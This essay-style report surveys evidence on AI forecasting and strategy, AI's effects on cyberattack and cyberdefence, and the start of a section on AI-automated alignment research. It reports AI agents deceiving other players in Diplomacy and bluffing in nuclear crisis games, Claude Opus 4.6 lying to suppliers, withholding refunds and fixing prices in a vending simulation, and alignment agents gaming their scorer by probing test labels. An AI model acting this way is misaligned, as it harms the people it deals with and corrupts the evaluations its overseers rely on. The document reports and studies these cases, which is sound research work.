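AI now forecasts world events about as well as the best people, but forecasting is only one part of strategy. An airline planning five years ahead also has to work out how its rivals will respond, choose a goal worth the money, stick to its plan through thousands of small decisions, and notice when the plan has stopped working. AI's record on these other parts is more mixed, and much of the evidence comes from models that are at least a year old.

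### Forecasting events

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest in which people and AI systems assign probabilities to about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September an AI won for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

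Luck strongly affects the results of a fifty-question contest, so how the AI systems did as a group is more informative than who won. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

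Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round the teams answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky streak on the shared ones could not earn a bot its place. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is

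100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A negative score means that the professionals were closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question for every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
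| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 50% to an event that the professionals put at 61%. They would score −0.26 if the professionals put it at 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time. The professionals could still have had a modest real lead, because the confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

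The best individuals are still mostly human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.1.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models without special tuning score a little over 61, though Alexander puts them only about six months behind the specialised systems.

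The Forecasting Research Institute, which made the benchmark, was cautious about the result. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. AI also has an advantage on the half of the benchmark that uses economic and other data series, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

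Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes further and raises two serious objections, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. One objection is that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams are known to do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. The Metaculus comparison mostly answers this, because its professionals kept their forecasts up to date and could talk to one another.

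The other objection is that AI may be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the benchmark shows forecasters the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably did better. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system matched the market without beating it, and its written reasoning relied on market trackers. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but companies can't do this for questions that have no market, such as whether a rival will open a second factory.

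A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, such as how a fare cut would affect an airline's profits. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, airlines may cut fares mostly when demand is already falling, so fare cuts would coincide with losses without causing them. To test whether AI can distinguish causes from coincidences like this, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real airline.

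### Modelling opponents

The board game Diplomacy has long been a test of how well AI understands other players. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and they can break their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Meta's Cicero, the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a high human level. A planning program predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves in response. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

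Cicero's success probably came more from its tactics than from its diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen further games with people. Cicero usually outplayed them on the board, but it was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without a planning program or special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and found that even fairly small ones could finish a game, though larger ones played best. In an earlier set of games, described in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Duffy, 2025), OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to leave an alliance by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and later eliminated Opus. The models in these games played one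 another, so the results rank them but don't show how any would do against a strong human player.

Simulated crises test strategy at higher stakes, but there is no agreed measure of good play. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models reasoned at length about what the other side believed, and they bluffed without being told to.

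Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won most of those with a deadline, so testing it in only one format would have given a very misleading picture of its ability.

Payne's games had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Overall, the models made similar choices to the experts. But telling a model that it was simulating pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made almost no difference to its choices, which suggests that the models did not understand how either group would act.

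Models can also understand an opponent without gaining an advantage. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, models worked out the other side's priorities early but didn't get better deals as a result. The final deals followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than what the two sides valued. An opponent who knew this could gain by opening with an extreme offer.

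### Planning over long periods

Running a small business is a convenient test of long-term planning because the results can be measured in money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine, for which they had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. None of these decisions is hard, but a single run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a model can read at once.

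The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But some runs failed badly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that every model had runs that went off course because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Newer models have very likely done better. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even double Opus 4.6's score would be only about a quarter of that. Staying coherent over a long run, which the original benchmark tested, is evidently much easier for AI than finding a really good plan.

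Opus 4.6 made some of its money in ways a real shop could not rely on. Andon Labs reported that the model promised refunds it never paid, lied to suppliers and, when it competed with other models, arranged to fix prices. The simulation had no courts or competition authority, so the same tactics would earn less in the real world and could lead to prosecution.

Real shops have been harder for AI than simulated ones. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to staff who asked politely, and lost money. Newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, later brought the shop mostly into profit. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run vending machine in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation. The original simulation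 didn't include customers who try to trick the shopkeeper for fun.

Games without a real opponent are a purer test of persistence. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's adventure game Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps. It could evidently pursue a distant goal for a very long time, but not efficiently.

### Choosing goals worth pursuing

Almost every test of strategy gives the model a goal, such as winning a game or making as much money as possible. Real strategists often do their most valuable work before they have a goal, when they decide which market to enter or which war to stay out of. Researchers face the same problem when they choose which questions to study.

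A customer of the office shop offered Claude $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claude said it would keep the request in mind, then did nothing. It could have made $85 on the order, but nothing in its routine of restocking and answering messages prompted it to treat the offer as an opportunity.

An experiment with real firms provides better evidence. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult by text message. The researchers detected no effect on the average firm's performance. Firms that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, and sensible-sounding advice may harm someone who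 can't judge whether it suits their business. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how good current advice is. But it suggests that much of the advice's value depended on what owners asked and which suggestions they followed.

How well the models did in Payne's crisis games depends on who defines success. A model that gained territory by using nuclear weapons did well by the rules, but few governments would regard that as a victory. None of the models settled early, though that might have been the best move in many of the games if they had been free to decide what was worth fighting over.

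### Adapting when a plan fails

Long plans usually run into something unexpected, so a strategist has to notice and respond. Wang and colleagues studied this in 95 failed runs by AI agents, most of them by teams answering research questions. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

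Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that needed to ask a co-worker called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, even though it had enough information on its screen to see what had gone wrong.

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A separate checker that read the evidence the agent ignored would have helped with more of the failures, and companies can add one without waiting for a better model.

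Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their figures don't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. Claude labelled the runs, though its labels mostly matched those that people had given the same runs. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, and models have improved a great deal at long tasks since then. Even so, the findings remain a warning that having the right information and revising a plan in light of it are separate abilities.

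### Why strategy is hard to measure

Suppose a strategist repeatedly chooses between two options, and we eventually learn which was better. Someone who tosses a coin will be right 50% of the time. How many decisions would it take to tell a strategist who is right 55% of the time from a coin-tosser?

With the usual standards (a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill and an 80% chance of detecting real skill), the number is

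n ≈ ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%, and the square roots measure how much luck affects each decision. At one major decision a month, the test would take 65 years. Testing a strategist who was right 60% of the time would take about 190 decisions, or 16 years.

Noise makes skill much harder to detect. Suppose the outcome points to the wrong option a quarter of the time, because a good decision met bad luck or a boom rescued a bad one. The skilled strategist then appears to be right only 52.5% of the time. This halves the gap from 50%, which roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, to about 3,100. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, which they rarely are. For example, an airline that buys the wrong aircraft will make many later decisions that look bad for the same reason.

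Forecasting is much easier to measure, because a forecaster can answer hundreds of questions a year and others can answer the same ones. Even so, 99 questions were too few to show a reliable difference between the professionals and the bots.

Games produce decisions quickly, but their rules are fixed. A Diplomacy player cannot invent a new kind of army or persuade a neutral country to join the war. Companies and governments do such things all the time, and some of the best strategies change the rules. Researchers can add options to a simulation, but only ones they have thought of.

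### Is strategy late, or only badly measured?

One view is that AI will master strategy later than most other skills because slow feedback and adapting opponents make it hard to learn. Another is that AI only seems to be slower at mastering strategy because the tests are bad, and it may already be better at strategy than anyone can show.

Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best tests, and AI has turned out to be excellent at it. Those tests worked equally well in 2025, when AI was far behind, so the gap was real, and it almost disappeared within a year. The results are better evidence that AI can catch up fast than that it was good all along, so they support the second view less than they might seem to.

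Other tests have also found weaknesses that measurement problems can't easily explain. One agent waited 81 turns for a reply to a message it had sent to the wrong person, which is a mistake by any standard, and the gap between $8,000 and $63,000 is large. These results support the view that strategy lags, at least for the models tested.

Strategic skill is hard to measure, which is a reason to expect AI to lag in it. Reinforcement learning has to distinguish good decisions from bad ones using the same noisy results that researchers have. If it takes hundreds of decisions to see that one way of running an airline is slightly better than another, a model needs at least that much experience to learn the difference directly. Simulations and general improvements in reasoning can partly reduce the need for such experience, and forecasting shows how much they can help when the questions are clear.

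On this evidence, AI matched professionals at forecasting in 2026, but nobody has shown that it matches them at strategy as a whole. AI could catch up soon, because planning and adapting depend on the same ability to carry out long tasks that has improved quickly in software. It will be hard to tell when it has, because a company that put an AI in charge of its strategy might need decades of results to know whether it had chosen well. Companies will probably have to decide how far to trust AI long before then.

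## Will AI help the defenders of computer systems before it helps attackers?

AI's first large effect on computer security seems to have been to help defenders. Software makers released fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began only in September. But a fix protects a system only once someone installs it, and AI does little to speed up installation. The defenders' head start may therefore be long enough to protect phones but much too short to protect power plants.

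### A skill that both sides need

Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws. An attacker then needs only one that gives useful access, while a defender has to repair every serious flaw, keep the system running in the meantime, and catch anyone who still gets in.

The best measurements cover finding and exploiting flaws. AISI applies the time-horizon method to tasks in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system, and focuses on a success rate of 80%. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which means the horizon grows almost sixfold each year rather than almost threefold. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

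Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI had put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster pace. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks. With only six long tasks, AISI could not tell how far past eight hours the new horizons reached, or whether a faster trend had begun.

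Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pace using its own set of 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It reached about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Giving one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, five times as many tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Spending more on tokens can therefore partly substitute for a better model. This helps whichever side can spend more, whether that is a large software company defending itself against a small gang or a hostile government attacking a small hospital.

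Neither set of tasks measures how well a model repairs a flaw or notices an intruder, so the trends describe the attacker's work better than the defender's.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI planted a weak route in its earlier simulated networks for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

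The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are on in the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the result does not show whether the model could stay hidden. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords but effectively started with a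 foothold inside the network, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

These limits matter much more to an attacker than to a defender. A company testing its own network can give the model a foothold, doesn't need it to hide, and may be able to get OpenAI's approval for a version with fewer restrictions. For that company, Zero Energy is close to a realistic trial. It suggests that a search costing a few hundred dollars can find ways through a network that security experts designed and reviewed, although the configuration mistake may have made some of them easier to find.

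Real products are still harder for AI than simulated networks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, with a concrete security goal for each challenge. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

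### From a flaw to an installed repair

Finding a flaw is the beginning of a defender's work. Four more steps follow, and AI helps less with the later ones.

| Step | What it involves | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching the code for flaws | AI and computing power |
| Confirm | Showing that a flaw is real and how serious it is | AI, with some human judgement |
| Repair | Changing the code without breaking what depends on it | AI drafts, human review |
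| Distribute | Preparing new versions and warning users | Coordination between people |
| Install | Testing the new version and restarting systems | People and old equipment |

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of most websites, went through all these steps in October 2026. An attacker could have used them to take control of a website's server. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that they had gone unnoticed for more than a decade because exploiting them took complicated technical work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key part in finding them, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). The same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so AI can evidently help defenders a great deal without being able to take over a hardened network.

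Confirming a flaw matters because AI can report flaws that do not exist, and maintainers who have to read hundreds of mistaken reports have less time for the real ones. A model can often check whether a flaw is real by building a test attack and running it against a private copy of the software. The PHP flaws were unusually hard to exploit. The security analyst Sanabria noted that two security companies apparently had working attacks that they did not publish, and that none of the public ones worked as far as he could tell.

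The best controlled test of how well AI repairs software flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help on real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied repairs for 11. Repair was not far behind discovery, even with models that are now old.

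Repairs have since reached a much larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with speeding up both finding and fixing flaws. His figures do not show how serious the flaws were or how many of the fixes AI wrote, so they are better evidence that AI has sped up the whole process than that it can repair software alone.

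Distributing repairs depends partly on keeping the flaws secret. PHP's maintainers had to prepare new versions of four supported branches before attackers learned of the flaws, and they narrowly failed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the official repair. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Both statements may be true, since word could have spread after the discovery. Defenders can therefore find a flaw first and still face attacks before they release a repair.

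Defenders can sometimes cover such a gap with a temporary filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the flawed software. CrowdSec, which sells this kind of protection, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it had a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official repair.

Installing the fix was the slowest step. The security firm Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations of PHP, and government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. Many older systems had no fix to install, because PHP's maintainers issued none for branches 8.1 and older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considered these low-risk as long as outsiders could not reach them.

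The defence mostly held. By 26 October CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses try to use the two flaws, but no mass exploitation. But one startup owner reported that hackers had stolen source code and leaked legal documents. Defenders were also lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. If they had been easier, attackers could have done enormous damage in four days.

### Repairs that cause outages

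Installing repairs quickly is also risky, because any change to a working system can break it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes problems that seemed to come from routine updates, security repairs and other malfunctions.

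Only the NSA's outage has a direct link to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after staff repaired the PHP flaws. The agency said its network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible if the maintenance included the repair. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, but said AI had not caused the outage. The government and most of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the outages.

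The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI has already made repairs dangerous, but better evidence of the disruption a bad repair can cause. The failure at the aviation agency, whatever its cause, stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A hospital manager who remembers that week has good reason to test the next urgent repair before installing it, but each day of testing gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw. Former security officials similarly warned in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

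### Guarding a live network

Defenders also have to detect and stop intruders, and AI may be slower to master this than repair. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they get a clear signal of whether an attack has worked. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reports Chismon's point that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a defender who blocks the wrong connection can shut down the business.

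Suppose, for example, that a network records a million events a day and ten of them belong to an intruder. An AI monitor flags 99% of the intruder's events and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will raise about ten correct alarms a day and 1,000 false ones. If the AI disconnected a computer after every alarm, it would cut off about a hundred innocent users for each correct alarm. A person can check the alarms first, but that gives a fast attacker time to act.

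This weakens part of the case for expecting AI to master cyberdefence early. That case relied on results being easy to check, as they are when AI repairs a booking page, but it is much harder to check whether disconnecting a ward's computers was the right decision. Attackers can also target the defending AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes attacks that hide instructions in text the system reads, or tamper with its data so that it gives wrong answers.

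Chismon's argument also has limits, because not every defensive action is risky. An AI can summarise reports of new threats, or collect the evidence behind an alarm, without changing the live system. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, asking one user to log in again is a good action to automate, and shutting down a power plant's control room is a very bad one. Better models should also raise fewer false alarms. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, only about half the alarms would be false.

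### The open-weight lag and the time to install

When a few companies own the best models, they can restrict who uses them for hacking and give defenders access first. That advantage shrinks when an open-weight model catches up, because its users can remove any safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

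AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on that network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

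Defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. For a given system,

margin = lag − time to prepare the repair − time to install it.

A positive margin means the repair is in place first. The table's installation times are assumptions, as is the one month allowed for AI-assisted defenders to find, confirm and repair a flaw and distribute the repair. Phones can download updates overnight, though makers usually release them in stages. A hospital has to check that the new version works with its medical software and devices, and then find a time when staff can do without the system. A power plant may have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

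| System | Time to install | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2 weeks | +2.5 months | +5.5 months |
| Hospital | 4 months | −1 month | +2 months |
| Power plant | 18 months | −15 months | −12 months |

The lag changes the outcome only for the hospital. The phone is safe at either lag, while the plant would have been nine months late even with the ten-month lag of 2025. Better AI for finding and repairing flaws would make little difference to these outcomes. If it cut the month of preparation to a day, every margin would improve by about a month, which would bring the hospital roughly level with attackers at the shorter lag. A shorter wait between shutdowns would help the plant far more.

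The rows also don't show the owners who are slower than most to install repairs. If half of the remaining PHP installations got the repair each month, 1.4 million of the original 22.6 million would still lack it after four months and about 177,000 after seven. The three extra months would cut the number of easy targets by a factor of eight, but attackers would still have plenty. These figures exclude installations that never get the repair.

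In some ways the table overstates the defenders' advantage. Attackers do not always have to wait for an open-weight model, because a repair reveals where the flaw was. Google has reported that hackers use AI to compare repaired software with the old version and work out what changed, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Attackers can therefore start work on the day a repair is released, which endangers anyone who has not yet installed it. Some attackers also have better models than the open-weight ones. CSIS notes that in most assessments China is expected to match the leading American models within about a year, if it has not already, and the NCSC has found criminals buying access to AI models from illegal resellers.

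The table is too harsh in one respect, because it counts only repair as protection. Operators who cannot update a plant's control system can often disconnect it from the internet, put a filter in front of it, or limit access to a few trusted computers. These measures leave the flaw in place but can keep most attackers from reaching it for 18 months.

It is also unclear whether the lag will stay this short. AISI measured it before any open-weight model had matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and cautioned that its result does not predict whether one will. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if the lag holds, open-weight models will match it between March and June 2027.

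### Could defence win in the long run?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can read their own source code, while an attacker often has only the finished product. They can search a program for flaws before its release, when repairs don't disrupt any users. One repair also protects every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each customer's system separately. If software makers ran the best available model on every new version, attackers with the same model or a weaker one would find far fewer flaws.

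Whether the number of flaws actually falls depends on how fast developers create new ones. If they add *a* flaws a month and remove a share *r* of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at

F = a / r.

A company that adds 20 flaws a month and removes 10% of its existing flaws each month will end up with about 200. If AI raises the share removed to 40%, the total falls to 50. But if the company also uses AI to write three times as much software with the same rate of mistakes, it adds 60 flaws a month and the total settles at 150. Defence still gains, but much less than it would from better repair alone. This is a practical concern, since CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10% of cases. However, AI could also check its own code before anyone uses it, which would reduce the number of flaws added.

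Even perfect software would not end break-ins. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as exposed passwords. An attacker can also trick an employee into handing over a password, and AI is already very persuasive in text once it has someone's attention. A company can make stolen passwords less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, but that again depends on people changing how they work.

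CSIS is optimistic that AI can transform defence if governments and companies coordinate and act quickly. Many organisations have put this off for years. CSIS also accepts that the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled tests, and that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition.

### Why attackers may gain first

The argument that attackers will do better during the transition starts from the cost of labour. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that skilled attackers have been scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left most small organisations to cruder automated attacks. An attack is worth trying if

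p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a small firm's data is worth $5,000 to a criminal, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. The average return is $250. No criminal would spend $2,000 of expert time on that, but an AI that charged $168, the median cost of a Zero Energy run, would make it profitable. The attacks do not have to become any more skilful for small firms to be in much greater danger.

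AI also makes defence cheaper for the same firm, which could pay for a similar search of its own network. But a search only finds problems, and a small firm may have nobody to fix them. Larger suppliers could take over much of this work, for example by running the firm's website and updating it automatically.

Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders build AI that can attack, use it only in controlled test networks, and turn what it learns into tools that can only defend. The proposal makes sense because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but keeping attack tools under control is difficult. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals are already using software that security testers designed to check their clients' defences.

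AI helped both defenders and attackers in 2026, but largely with different problems. Software makers used it to remove flaws that nobody had known about. In September, after a summer of record repairs, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, but by late November the NCSC had. The attackers were using cheap open-weight models and resold access, and they exploited only old flaws that organisations had neglected. Ordinary measures, such as installing the previous year's repairs, would have stopped many of these attacks without AI.

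By the thresholds for arrival, AI matches professionals at finding flaws, and the PHP case suggests that it can find some that the best people miss. It has also changed outcomes in the world, because software makers have issued repairs for flaws it found. There is much less evidence on whether AI can catch a skilled intruder. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, but this will mainly test whether an attacking model can get past them.

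In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of spending too little on technology. A power plant that installs repairs only every 18 months will have one or two chances to do so in that time.

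## Will AI speed up alignment research before the rest of AI research?

AI agents can already beat human researchers at alignment problems where a computer can score the answer. But much alignment research can't be scored reliably, while most capabilities research can, so AI will probably speed up capabilities research more at first. That forecast is based on rough judgements, and a few kinds of safety research could keep pace with capabilities research.

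### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the work they are marking. Researchers study this problem in miniature. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers then measure how close the strong model comes to the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

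PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The three terms are the accuracies of the weak model (the teacher), the strong model trained on the teacher's labels (the student), and the strong model trained on correct labels (the ceiling). If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 65% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train models to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. They came up with ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code through a forum. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

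The agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost about $16,800 at the $150 an hour that a later Anthropic study paid. The agents worked about seven times as many hours for roughly the same money. A company can also start another nine agents immediately, whereas hiring two more alignment researchers may take months.

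The best method also worked on datasets of mathematics and programming answers, but another strong one failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by half a point, which could easily be noise. The researchers suspected they had adapted it badly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of particular models and datasets. A PGR of 0.97 on small models is therefore far from a solution for large ones.

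The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. On the mathematics data, they ignored the teacher and picked the most common answer to a problem, which was often correct. They also worked out the correct labels for some test examples by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. When the researchers blocked some tricks, the agents found others.

### Ten known faults

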